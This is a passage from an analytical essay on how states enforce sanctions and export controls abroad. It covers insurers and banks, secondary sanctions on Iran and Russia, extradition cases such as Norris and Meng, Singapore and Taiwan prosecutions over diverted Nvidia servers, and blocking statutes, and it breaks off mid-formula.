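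Insurers have similar power over shipping. Most ports will not admit a large tanker without insurance against oil spills, and about a dozen mutual insurers, many of them in Britain and Scandinavia, cover roughly 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. In December 2022 the G7 countries and the European Union used this power against Russia by allowing their companies to insure and carry Russian crude only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. A shipowner with a Western insurer had a legal duty to respect that price, even if the buyer was an Indian refinery that had no such duty. Russia responded by assembling a fleet of old tankers with obscure insurance, which kept much of its oil moving and left coastal states unsure who would pay for a spill.

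Suppliers can apply pressure by withholding spare parts, software updates or repairs, but only if the product is hard to replace. A refinery can buy ordinary pumps from dozens of manufacturers, but it may have only two or three sources for the catalyst that its equipment needs.

In August 2026 the US Treasury began a campaign against Iran that relies heavily on companies of this kind. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Launches Sweeping New Iran Sanctions Campaign*, reports that the campaign extended the threat of secondary sanctions to the shipping sector and named dozens of companies, individuals and vessels. A shipowner who carries Iranian oil on one voyage now risks losing Western business for the whole fleet.

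### German banks at home and abroad

Banks with offices in several countries offer a useful comparison because their owners stay the same while the law and its enforcement vary. Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023), in *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, used regulatory data on German banks to compare how their offices in Germany and their affiliates abroad responded to sanctions that Germany imposed on behalf of the European Union and the United Nations between 2002 and 2015. There were eleven episodes, according to an earlier version of the study by Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch.

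The earlier version uses differences-in-differences, which compares the change in lending to sanctioned countries with the change in lending to others over the same period. Suppose lending to a sanctioned country falls from €100 million to €70 million while lending to similar countries rises from €100 million to €110 million. Without the sanctions, lending to the sanctioned country would presumably also have reached €110 million, so the estimated effect is a fall of about 36 percent.

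Efing and colleagues found that banks in Germany cut their lending to sanctioned countries by about 37 percent, while their foreign affiliates often increased theirs. Some of these affiliates were in countries that had not imposed the sanctions. But lending rose even at affiliates in countries that had imposed the same sanctions as Germany, if those countries had weak institutions and anti-crime policies.

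The study suggests that enforcement mattered more than conviction, because owners who thought it wrong to lend to these countries would presumably have stopped their affiliates from doing it. But the lending may also be explained by head offices not following every loan that a distant subsidiary made, or by affiliates that already knew the region picking up customers whom other lenders had dropped.

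The two versions of the study also differ on the affiliates. In the 2018 version, the average affiliate did not change its lending, and only affiliates in countries with low financial standards showed a relative increase. The cut by banks in Germany, 38 percent in that version, is therefore the firmer result. Financial sanctions usually target particular people and companies, but the study measured lending to whole countries. The affiliates' extra loans may therefore all have been lawful, as may some of the loans that banks in Germany gave up.

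### The threat of December 2023

BNP's offence depended on payments that passed through New York. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that applies even without such payments. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that the order targets conduct wholly outside the United States and covers even indirect support for Russia's military industry, such as helping a customer with a deal. A Chinese bank that handles a yuan payment for machine tools going from Shenzhen to Moscow can therefore lose its dollar accounts. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the December order's reach by treating everyone it had sanctioned under its main Russia order, including Russia's largest banks, as part of the military industry.

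Trade figures suggest the threat had an effect, at least for a time. In early 2024, Russian importers complained that Chinese banks were delaying or returning their payments. Chinese customs figures for March 2024 showed exports to Russia down roughly 15 percent from a year earlier, after a long period of growth. But total trade between the two countries still reached a record of about $245 billion that year.

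National totals cannot show how much of the fall in March the threat caused, because Russian demand also changes and exports had been unusually high a year before. Comparing Chinese banks that do a lot of dollar business with banks that do hardly any would be more informative. If only the first group stopped serving Russian customers, the threat would be the most likely reason. The threat may also have raised the cost of trade more than it reduced the volume. An exporter who used to be paid through a large state bank might turn to a small regional bank and a broker who charges 3 percent. That fee would be $30,000 on a $1 million sale, which hurts but may not stop the sale.

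### Lawful trade that banks refuse

A bank that fears a foreign penalty may also over-comply, avoiding lawful dealings as well as forbidden ones and dropping customers who have done nothing wrong. The December 2023 order encouraged this because it exposes banks to sanctions for dealing with certain Russian targets "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). Acting in good faith therefore does not fully protect a bank.

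A hypothetical bank handles 100,000 payments a year with a country under sanctions and earns $50 on each, or $5 million in total. Only 100 of the payments are forbidden, and the bank's checks catch 95 of them. Each of the other five has a 1 percent chance of leading to a $200 million penalty, so the bank can expect to lose $10 million a year in penalties. Since this is more than it earns, the bank is better off leaving the country, even though that also ends 99,900 lawful payments. Better checks might solve the problem, but the bank will still leave if they cost more than $5 million a year.

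Sanctions often hurt people they were supposed to spare. US sanctions on Iran exempt food and medicine, but exporters have had such trouble finding banks willing to take the money that the Swiss and American governments set up a special payment channel for Swiss companies. A trial payment in January 2020 covered about €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs. US Treasury rules already allowed most humanitarian aid to Syria, but banks wanted reassurance, so the Treasury issued a temporary licence for relief payments after the earthquake of February 2023.

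A government that imposes sanctions may welcome some over-compliance, since it adds pressure without requiring more investigators. But over-compliance is difficult to reverse. When the government wants a particular trade to continue, it has to persuade banks to take a risk for a small fee, and a licence it can withdraw next year may not convince them. Over-compliance can also make a rule less legitimate among people who might have accepted its aim, because those who cannot get medicine have little reason to see the medical exemption as sincere.

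### Iranian oil, paid for in yuan

The threat of exclusion has much less force against buyers who hardly use dollars. For years the main customers for Iran's sanctioned oil have been independent Chinese refineries, which traders call teapots because most are small. They sell fuel mainly within China and can pay in yuan through banks with little foreign business, and Iran can spend the yuan on Chinese goods. In 2025 China bought about 1.4 million barrels a day, more than 80 percent of the oil Iran shipped.

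The refineries buy Iranian oil because it is cheap. At a discount of $8 a barrel, a refinery that takes 50,000 barrels a day saves about $146 million a year. If its only asset within American reach is a $2 million deposit, it saves more than it stands to lose, even if it is certain to be caught. The Chinese order of May 2026 also protects five of these refineries.

Sanctions can create specialists in the trade they forbid. In 2012 the US Treasury cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, from the US financial system for dealing with Iranian banks. The bank then had little left to lose in the United States and kept handling Iranian business. But in 2018 it reportedly told customers that it would stop taking Iranian payments, apparently to protect its parent, the state oil company CNPC, which operates worldwide.

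Some of the refineries belong to large companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil* describes Hengli as one of the largest companies in the network that buys sanctioned oil. A group of that size usually has foreign suppliers and customers, so it probably has more to lose from sanctions than a single refinery in Shandong.

The trade fell sharply in 2026, mainly because the United States blocked the oil, not because it persuaded or frightened the buyers. The United States and Iran were at war, and the US navy resumed a blockade of Iran's ports on 13 July, after a deal to halt the fighting broke down. Traders then had fewer cargoes to offer because they had already sold much of the oil at sea (Liu and Chen, *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, 2026). By late August, China's imports of Iranian oil had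 nearly halved since the start of the war (Gnana, *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*, 2026). The Iranian oil stored on tankers in Asian waters had run out by mid-October (International Business Times, *The U.S. Keeps Blocking Iran's Ports*, 2026). In November, the refineries were buying from Iraq and other suppliers instead (Kısa Dalga, *ABD'nin deniz ablukası*, 2026).

The Treasury kept adding sanctions during the blockade. In October it targeted what it called the remnants of Iran's shadow fleet, the ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Operation Economic Outcast Neutralizes Iranian Regime's Remaining Shadow Fleet Network*). It later targeted the "oil trustees" who arrange Iran's sales abroad, and stated that no Iranian oil was on the water outside the blockade (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Operation Economic Outcast Targets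 Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran's Oil Sector*). But the Wall Street Journal's *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz* (2026) found in December that some cargoes were still getting out. According to the passage that Political Wire quotes, the large crude tankers had stopped, but Iran was still sending cooking gas to Asia, trucking oil into Iraq and moving some across the Caspian Sea.

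A blockade restricts supply whether or not the buyer cooperates, so the fall is weak evidence on whether secondary sanctions can change what a refinery buys. Price clearly can, since AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026) reported that the independent refineries turned to cheaper crude from Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar during the interim peace deal, even though Iran was exporting more.

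The earlier sanctions made Iran's oil trade less profitable, though they did not end it. Refineries demanded a discount partly because the oil was risky to handle. A discount of $8 a barrel on 1.4 million barrels a day would have cost Iran about $4 billion a year.

### The sanctions law of September 2026

On 18 September 2026 President Trump signed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act. Most of the act concerns Russia, but its Iranian part extends an existing sanctions law through 2031. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *President signs Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (2026), the act provides for sanctions on foreign banks that carry out significant transactions with named Russian banks, including Sberbank, VTB and Gazprombank. The president need not impose them if the treasury secretary finds they would not serve American economic or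 foreign policy interests. bne IntelliNews' *Graham's "hellish" Russian sanctions bill moving forward* noted that a draft could affect Chinese, Indian and Turkish banks.

The law also authorises tariffs on certain countries that buy Russian oil or gas or help Russia evade oil sanctions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) explains. Tariffs could put pressure on a refinery with no American business, but only by punishing others. A furniture maker that sells to the United States would pay because a refinery in its own country bought Russian crude. The furniture maker might lobby its government to stop the purchases, or it might just resent the United States.

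On 16 October, two days before the main measures were due to take effect, Trump waived the new sanctions and tariffs on Russia. The waiver "effectively neutralizes the law", according to ABC News' *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia* (2026), though older sanctions on Russia remain. Trump wanted Russian energy to help bring prices down, according to CBS News' *Trump waives tariffs on largest buyers of Russian oil* (2026). In March, when Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed and oil prices were rising, the government had similarly licensed sales of Russian oil already at sea, as the Maritime Executive's *U.S. Issues 30-Day License for Delivery and Sale of Russian Oil* (2026) reported.

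Cutting off a foreign buyer can hurt the country that does it, and foreign banks know this. If a bank thinks exclusion would cost it $100 million but that Washington is 90 percent likely to waive the penalty, its expected loss is only $10 million. Waivers for one country's banks may also weaken threats against banks elsewhere.

### Does leverage make legitimacy unnecessary?

BNP Paribas paid its US penalty although France's president objected, and European companies left Iran after 2018 although their governments wanted them to stay. A state with enough leverage mostly does not need large foreign companies with a lot of dollar business to agree with its rules. A bank that would otherwise lose its New York accounts will probably turn away a forbidden customer, whatever its directors think of American policy.

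But fear of penalties only makes banks do what the enforcing state can check. A bank that wants to avoid a penalty will screen names against a list and keep records to show that it did. It has much less reason to tell the US government about a customer who seems suspicious but whose papers are in order. BNP's compliance officer, for example, warned colleagues rather than American prosecutors. Insider reporting therefore still depends partly on whether insiders see the rules as legitimate.

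Another objection is that heavy use of sanctions drives people to build ways around them. Jacob Lew, then US treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that overusing sanctions could push business away from the dollar and weaken later sanctions. The United States has used them more widely since. An order of May 2026 allowed it to penalise a wide range of foreigners for dealings with Cuba. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs compares the scope of this power to that of US powers over trade with Iran and Russia.

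A simple example illustrates the reasoning behind Lew's warning. Suppose that companies in one country lose $300 million a year because they cannot use dollars, and that an alternative payment system would cost $1 billion to build and $50 million a year to run. The system would pay for itself in four years, or sooner if a second country under similar sanctions joined and shared the cost. Once the system exists, the next company threatened with exclusion from the dollar can use it instead.

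Everyday use of the dollar has declined little so far. It was on one side of 89 percent of currency trades in April 2025, slightly more than three years earlier, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Its share of the world's official currency reserves fell from about 65 percent in 2016 to about 57 percent in 2025, but sanctions may explain only part of that fall, because central banks had other reasons to diversify.

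These global figures are a poor test of the reply, however, because a workaround only has to carry the forbidden trade, not replace the dollar. The 1.4 million barrels a day that China bought from Iran were little more than 1 percent of world oil consumption, and paying for them in yuan barely affected the dollar's position. Russia and China now settle more than 90 percent of their trade in their own currencies, according to officials in both countries. Sanctions also drive out the buyers with the most to lose, so the remaining trade passes to buyers who have little to fear from the next threat.

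Wider agreement among states can close some of these routes. Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch (2017), in *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows*, found that sanctions quickly reduced money flows between Germany and the target in both directions. But when the European Union had acted alone, flows between Germany and the target's main trading partners rose, which they interpret as evasion. The difference from UN sanctions may arise because those legally bind the trading partners too, not because the partners' bankers believed the sanctions were right. Some of the extra money may also have paid for ordinary trade. Still, the finding suggests that leverage works better when the target's trading partners have agreed to the rule.

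## Asking local courts and prosecutors for help

The threat of exclusion from American markets has little effect on a trader who has no American bank, customers or property. To punish that trader, the United States needs help from the country where the trader lives. It can ask that country's courts to collect a fine, ask its government to extradite the trader, or hope that its prosecutors bring their own case. These efforts are usually much more likely to succeed if the trader lied to somebody.

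### Courts do not collect foreign fines

In *The Antelope* (1825), a case about a captured slave ship, Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Courts in Britain and other common-law countries apply the same principle to foreign taxes and, less consistently, to other laws that serve a government's public aims. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to let India collect tax from an English company that had sold its business in Delhi. If BIS fined a trading company in Singapore $5 million, it could not expect a Singapore court to order payment, even if the violation were clear. European regulators face the same obstacle when companies abroad don't pay data-protection fines.

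The usual justification for refusing to collect a foreign state's penalties is that collecting a penalty is an act of government, so a court that did it would be letting the foreign state govern in the court's own country. The court would also have to decide which foreign policies deserved its help, and a refusal could offend an ally. But refusing all such requests lets people keep money they owe under a law they knowingly broke. States that trust each other can agree to collect for one another, as members of the European Union do with taxes and many fines.

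Attempts to enforce export laws abroad have also failed. Under New Zealand law, historic objects exported without permission were forfeit to the Crown. When Māori carvings exported this way came up for auction in London, New Zealand sued to get them back. The Court of Appeal ruled against it in 1982, partly because the judges thought an English court should not enforce a law of this kind. The House of Lords also ruled against New Zealand, but on the narrower ground that the carvings would have become the Crown's property only if officials had seized them.

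English courts will, however, refuse to help someone break a friendly country's law. After the Second World War, India banned exports of jute to South Africa because of the way South Africa treated Indians. Two traders agreed on a sale of Indian jute bags for delivery in Genoa, both knowing the bags would go on to South Africa. The seller backed out and the buyer sued, but in *Regazzoni v Sethia* (1958) the House of Lords would not enforce the contract. India collected no fine, but English courts might likewise refuse to help a chip broker whose supplier takes the money and keeps the servers, which makes smuggling a little riskier.

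### Matching the offence or the conduct

In an extradition case, the local court does not impose the foreign penalty itself, so the principle about penal laws does not prevent extradition. The main obstacle is dual criminality, which countries test for in two ways. The UK Supreme Court's *El-Khouri (Appellant) v Government of the United States of America (Respondent)* (2025) calls them the offence test and the conduct test. Under the offence test, the judge compares the legal elements of the foreign offence with those of a local one. Under the conduct test, the judge decides whether what the suspect allegedly did would be a crime locally, whatever the foreign statute calls it.

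Suppose an American statute makes it a crime to export certain chips without a licence by lying about their destination. The country where the suspect lives has an ordinary law against fraud but no chip controls. The request would probably fail under a strict offence test, because the American offence requires a controlled chip and a missing licence, and fraud requires neither. It could succeed under the conduct test because the lie may be fraud, but if the suspect had told everyone the truth, it would fail under both tests.

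Britain and Canada both use the conduct test. The House of Lords adopted it in 2008 because comparing the legal ingredients of offences had long complicated and delayed extradition, and because nearly all common-law countries had already chosen it.

A suspect can still escape extradition for an act that both countries punish. Joseph El-Khouri, who lived in Britain, allegedly paid for inside information about mergers involving six American companies and made nearly $2 million by betting on their share prices through a broker in Britain. Insider dealing is a crime in both countries, although the British regulator had investigated and found too little evidence to prosecute. Nearly everything he allegedly did took place in Britain, and the only act in the United States was paying a middleman's hotel bill in New York.

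When the alleged acts took place outside the country seeking extradition, British law requires the judge to imagine the two countries' roles reversed. In El-Khouri's case, the UK Supreme Court therefore imagined someone in the United States betting through an American broker on the shares of British companies. British insider-dealing law would not have covered that person, so the court set El-Khouri free in February 2025. It reasoned that Britain should allow other states as much legal reach abroad as it claims for itself, but no more.

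The same test could block the extradition of traders accused of breaking re-export controls. Suppose a trader sends American chips to China from a warehouse near London, and Britain has an identical ban on exporting chips to China. The judge would have to decide whether British law would punish someone in California for sending British chips on to China. If it would not, Britain could not extradite the trader to the United States, though British prosecutors could bring a case themselves. Extradition might therefore fail even under an AI agreement in which every member bans the same act. Members might also have to extend their bans to conduct abroad or agree to waive this part of the test.

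### Norris: the cartel and the cover-up

In 2004 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted Ian Norris, a former chief executive of Morgan Crucible, a British maker of carbon products. One count accused him of fixing prices with competitors between 1989 and 2000, and three concerned obstruction of the American investigation. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *House of Lords Hands Norris a Victory in Extradition Battle* (2008), Morgan's American subsidiaries had already paid substantial fines, and most of the company's staff had immunity under a plea bargain that did not cover Norris.

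Britain did not make price-fixing a crime until 2003, after the alleged cartel had ended. The United States argued that the cartel nevertheless amounted to conspiracy to defraud, an old common-law offence. The House of Lords held that an agreement to fix prices was not criminal without some aggravating feature, such as misrepresentation, intimidation or violence, and nobody had alleged one in Norris's case. No British court had ever convicted anyone for price-fixing alone. Treating it as a crime afterwards would have punished people for something that was not clearly criminal when they did it.

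The House of Lords let the obstruction charges stand. Norris argued that obstructing an investigation in Pennsylvania was not an offence under English law. But the Lords treated the conduct and the investigation as if both had taken place in England, and held that the obstruction would have been a crime there even though the investigation was into price-fixing.

Norris fought extradition for two more years. In *Norris v Government of United States of America* (2010), he argued that extraditing him for a merely ancillary offence would do disproportionate harm to his and his wife's family life. The UK Supreme Court (2010) unanimously dismissed his appeal. Under the terms of his extradition, American prosecutors could not try him for price-fixing. They alleged that he and others had written false accounts of meetings with competitors to mislead investigators. Midpage's *United States v. Norris*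 (2010) records that the jury convicted him of conspiracy and acquitted him on the other two counts. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison and fined $25,000, according to the National Law Review.

Norris could have stayed in England if he had fixed prices but not tried to hide it from investigators. The United States pursued him because of the cartel but could punish him only for the cover-up.

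### Meng: a lie that mattered because of sanctions

The obstruction in Norris's case would have been a crime in many countries, whatever their view of cartels. In *United States v. Meng* (2020), decided by the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the lie was harder to separate from the foreign rule behind it. Canadian police had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States.

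The full judgment sets out the allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Reuters had reported that Skycom, a company with close ties to Huawei, had offered American computer equipment to an Iranian buyer. HSBC, one of Huawei's banks, asked about the reports. In August 2013 Meng gave a presentation to an HSBC executive at a Hong Kong restaurant. She allegedly said that Huawei had sold its shares in Skycom and that the two companies merely did business together, when Huawei still controlled Skycom. HSBC kept Huawei as a customer and later offered it $900 million in credit.

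In December 2012, HSBC had settled an earlier American sanctions case by agreeing to pay well over a billion dollars and commit no further violations. Its American subsidiary cleared dollar payments for Huawei companies, so any hidden business they had with Iran could expose HSBC to new penalties.

Canada had repealed most of its sanctions on Iran by 2016, so the Canadian government, arguing for the United States, described Meng's conduct as fraud. Fraud in Canada requires a dishonest act that causes a loss or a risk of loss. Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes rejected the government's argument that any lie to a lender puts the lender at risk. She held that the lie must concern something that could really cost the lender money, and that every such risk in the evidence arose from American sanctions. But she accepted the government's argument that the court could consider those sanctions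 as context, and ruled that the alleged conduct could amount to fraud. She did not rule on whether the evidence was strong enough to send Meng for trial.

Meng's lawyers objected that this made Canada help to enforce sanctions it had deliberately dropped. If everything had happened in Canada, a Vancouver bank would have broken no law by serving a company that traded with Iran, so the lie would have put nothing at risk. Fraud requires harm, and here the harm existed only because of American law. If that were enough for extradition, a state could use it to enforce almost any rule that other countries reject, by penalising banks for serving violators and then waiting for the violators to lie to their banks.

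The lawyers also warned that a court could end up enforcing repugnant laws. In 1860, most judges on a Canadian court were willing to send back John Anderson, who had escaped slavery in Missouri and killed a man who tried to recapture him. The killing could be seen as murder only if the judges considered Missouri's slave laws, because otherwise the man had no right to seize him. Anderson eventually went free, as National Magazine notes in its commentary on Meng's case.

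Holmes answered that Canadian law still decided what counted as fraud, and that the sanctions only explained why HSBC was at risk. Canada could prosecute someone who lied in Canada and so exposed an American bank to American penalties, and she saw no reason why extradition should be narrower. She also relied on a 1905 case in which a Canadian judge treated a false oath in California as perjury, although the official who took it had no authority in Canada. She cited a later tax evasion case in which Ontario courts accepted that German law could determine what counted as income. Holmes reasoned that if courts ignored foreign law altogether, they often could not see why a fraudster had lied or how the victim stood to lose, and many international frauds would fall outside extradition.

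Holmes held that economic sanctions are not fundamentally contrary to Canadian values in the way slave laws are. Canada's justice minister must also refuse extradition where it would be unjust or oppressive, and courts can review the minister's decision.

The reply about fraud is persuasive in HSBC's case. The bank could lose money to American regulators whatever Canada thought of their rules, and it was entitled to an honest answer. The reply about slavery does not settle the many cases where a foreign rule is unwelcome but much less offensive than slavery, such as a boycott of a friendly country. A minister deciding whether such a rule is oppressive will probably face pressure from both governments.

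Meng's alleged lie was also told in Hong Kong, not in the United States. Under the Canadian test, a court treats the conduct as if it had taken place in Canada. A British court following El-Khouri would have to consider whether Britain would claim jurisdiction over a comparable lie told abroad, and the United States conceded in El-Khouri that offences under Britain's main fraud statute do not cover conduct abroad. Other British laws might have covered the lie, but the result in London is hard to predict.

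Canada faced serious retaliation for helping. Nine days after the arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. China released them in September 2021, on the day Meng flew home under an agreement with American prosecutors in which she accepted that some of her statements to HSBC had been untrue. The United States then withdrew its extradition request. A government that expects such retaliation may prefer not to make the arrest.

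### Singapore's server cases

A local prosecution avoids extradition. Singapore does not enforce American chip controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to get round them. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, described fraud as making false statements to get people to do what they otherwise would not have done. It was therefore an offence to misstate the servers' final destination, whether or not Singapore restricted their export.

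The main case began with an anonymous tip-off. Police suspected that servers from American suppliers, probably containing Nvidia chips, had passed through Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. The Online Citizen's *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the investigation covered 22 people and companies. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* values the servers at more than US$390 million.

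The tip led to the charges against three Aperia executives, who allegedly misled Dell and other suppliers about the end user between November 2023 and February 2025. The fraud charges carry up to 20 years in prison. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly pretended to Super Micro that he worked for a company called Luxuriate Your Life, which would keep the servers and lease them out. Chua reports that police froze about S$1 million in bank accounts and barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. According to The Straits Times, Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, faced 11 charges by July 2026 and had allegedly put more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house.

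According to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026), the fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, faces 41 charges of consenting to money laundering by two companies he helped to run. Each charge covers one transaction in which the companies allegedly acquired servers from Aperia. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. On this theory, a person who never spoke to Dell can commit a crime by buying servers that someone else obtained from Dell by lying. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

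AsiaOne reported that Singapore had charged five people and six companies by 13 November 2026. The charges are allegations that the courts may yet reject.

The objection in Meng's case applies here too. Dell might want to know its end users for commercial reasons, such as preventing buyers from reselling at a discount. But if the buyer planned to send the servers to China, the truth would have mattered mainly because American law forbade the sale. Singapore's fraud law therefore helps enforce a rule that Singapore has not adopted. Singapore's government can reply that it protects honest dealing in Singapore and would do the same for any supplier that cared where its goods went. It has a strong interest in its reputation as a place to do business, which suffers if suppliers cannot rely on what its companies tell them.

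### Forged papers in Taiwan

Taiwan's first crackdown on AI chip smuggling took a similar form. In May 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung sought to detain three people suspected of using forged documents to export Super Micro servers. The Taipei Times article *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) noted that the crackdown did not mean Taiwan was adopting American controls on AI processors.

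On 24 August the prosecutors indicted a larger group, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes the alleged scheme. A sales company called Flying Tiger had got onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers, who had to document the end user and end use and were not allowed to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, Nvidia and Super Micro staff also had to inspect the site where the servers would go.

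Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers. The defendants allegedly knew that the data centre named in the order had too little electricity and bandwidth for that many, but the Nvidia manager told the company that the checks were complete. Super Micro then agreed to the sale. Seventy-four servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan. Prosecutors say that the person in charge of Flying Tiger, who was still at large at the time of the indictment, received more than US$21.2 million from the resales, or about $286,000 a server.

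The main charges are forgery and breach of trust, the offence of betraying the interests of those one acts for. Three people are also charged with aggravated breach of trust over false invoices that allegedly helped hide the money. According to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors asked for the maximum five-year sentence for four of the nine defendants. Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrest of its two former employees. As in Singapore, the accusations are unproven.

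Breach of trust is useful to prosecutors because insiders at the supplier allegedly knew about the plan. A buyer cannot deceive a sales manager who knows about it, but the manager can still betray an employer who is unaware of it. Nvidia and Super Micro had their own rules against such sales because American law exposed them to penalties.

### What punishing lies catches and misses

In both places, prosecutors are punishing a lie rather than the export. This catches brokers who cannot get servers honestly, the executives who sign false papers and, if the theory against Shi succeeds, some of the people who buy from them. It also makes extradition easier, since lying to a supplier is likely to be an offence in both countries. It may also encourage insiders to come forward. An employee who thinks American chip controls are unfair may still object to forging documents, and can report the forgery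 to the local police without seeming to work for a foreign government. Nobody has said publicly who sent the tip in Singapore, so that case does not show that an insider came forward for this reason.

The method fails when nobody lies, as in the earlier example of a trading company whose supplier knew the destination. It can also fail because the seller never asks about the destination. Suppose a company in Singapore is closing down and sells its used servers to a local trader without asking where they are going. The trader then ships them to China with accurate customs papers. American law may forbid the sale, but nobody in Singapore has been deceived. A trader may also have planned to keep the servers, then resold them six months later after getting a better offer. Unless the trader had promised to report any resale, it would be difficult to find a false statement. A government can close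 these gaps by making the export itself an offence, as Malaysia did with its permit rule.

Lies can also be hard to prove when the evidence is abroad. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company based there, in February 2025 (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). American agents and Singapore officials checked the company together that June (The Business Times, *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*, 2026). But the authorities found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, a former director, had made inaccurate declarations about server purchases (Koh, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, 2026). Singapore asked for information about Super Micro in 2025 but had received little help by November 2026.

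On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, alleging that it had diverted advanced chips to China. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his country's own investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The Commerce Department can blacklist a foreign company without a trial, but a prosecutor in Singapore has to prove who made which statement, that it was false, and that the person knew it was false.

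Countries seeking help do not always share information with local authorities either. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The following month Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that the United States had not approached it to share information about any involvement of Singapore companies or residents. Local police cannot act on lies they do not know about, though American investigators may have had good reasons for not sharing information, such as protecting a source.

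### Making the buyer say where the goods are going

End-user declarations matter because local prosecutors can charge a buyer who lies in one. American law makes suppliers liable for sales they know to be forbidden, so suppliers have a reason to make each buyer state in writing who will use the servers and where. A buyer who plans to divert the servers must either tell the truth and lose the sale or lie and risk a local fraud charge. The lie is probably an offence under existing local law, even if the diversion itself breaches only foreign law.

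This could change the decision of the dealer described earlier, who stood to make $200,000 from a diversion abroad and expected to lose only $10,000. Suppose the supplier now requires a declaration, local police detect 10 percent of such frauds, and the dealer would pay $1.5 million to avoid the likely prison sentence. That adds $150,000 to the expected cost. If the dealer also values a clear conscience about lying to the supplier and the risk to their reputation at $30,000 each, the total comes to $220,000, which is more than the dealer would make from the diversion.

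The wording of the declaration matters because a buyer who plans to resell the next day may be able to truthfully sign "We are the purchaser", but would find it much harder to honestly sign "We will operate these servers at this address for three years and will tell you before we move them". A supplier can also ask every six months whether the buyer still has the servers, so that a buyer who changes plans later has to report it or lie. If each reseller has to obtain the same declaration from its own customer, the obligation can continue through several sales. It helps if the person who signs lives in the country and has read the form, because a prosecutor can do little with the signature of a hired director who has left.

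However, someone still has to check the declarations. In the Taiwanese case, the suppliers required documents, an approved buyer and a site inspection, but 74 servers allegedly still reached China because people responsible for the checks helped to evade them. Honest buyers have to complete the same forms, and if they come to see the forms as a foreign formality, they may begin to feel that a false answer is no worse than falsely claiming to have read the terms and conditions.

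## Laws that forbid compliance with foreign rules

Singapore and Taiwan have helped the United States enforce its chip controls without adopting them, by prosecuting people who lied to suppliers. Other governments penalise companies for obeying a foreign rule. The European Union has had a blocking statute since 1996 but has rarely enforced it. China left its own unused for five years, then issued its first order under it in May 2026.

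### How a blocking statute works

A government first identifies the foreign measure it objects to. The EU lists American laws in an annex to its statute, while a Chinese ministry examines a measure and then announces that people may not comply with it. The EU statute forbids complying with the listed laws, so the same act can be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason for it. A German bank may close an Iranian customer's account because the customer keeps overdrawing it, but not because of American sanctions.

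Suppose a German manufacturer cancels an Iranian company's €3 million order for pumps, citing American sanctions. The German authorities can fine the manufacturer, and the buyer can sue for its losses or ask a court to treat the cancellation as void. The manufacturer could have asked the European Commission for permission to comply, but it would have had to show that defying the sanctions would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's.

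A company caught between two laws can also ask the US Treasury to license the deal, or move the business to a separate company with no American staff, parts or money. Many leave the market and give a commercial reason. Using the blocking statute as a defense in an American court seldom works. In 2001 executives of Purolite, a Pennsylvania company accused of selling water-purification resins to Cuba through foreign affiliates, argued that Canadian, British and European blocking laws had compelled the sales. A federal judge in Philadelphia rejected the argument because those laws forbade people to obey the American embargo but did not require anyone to sell to Cuba.

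In the model used earlier, a person complies with a foreign rule when the gain from violating it, G, is less than pF + M + S. A blocking statute makes compliance costly too, so the condition becomes

G + qB < pF + M + S

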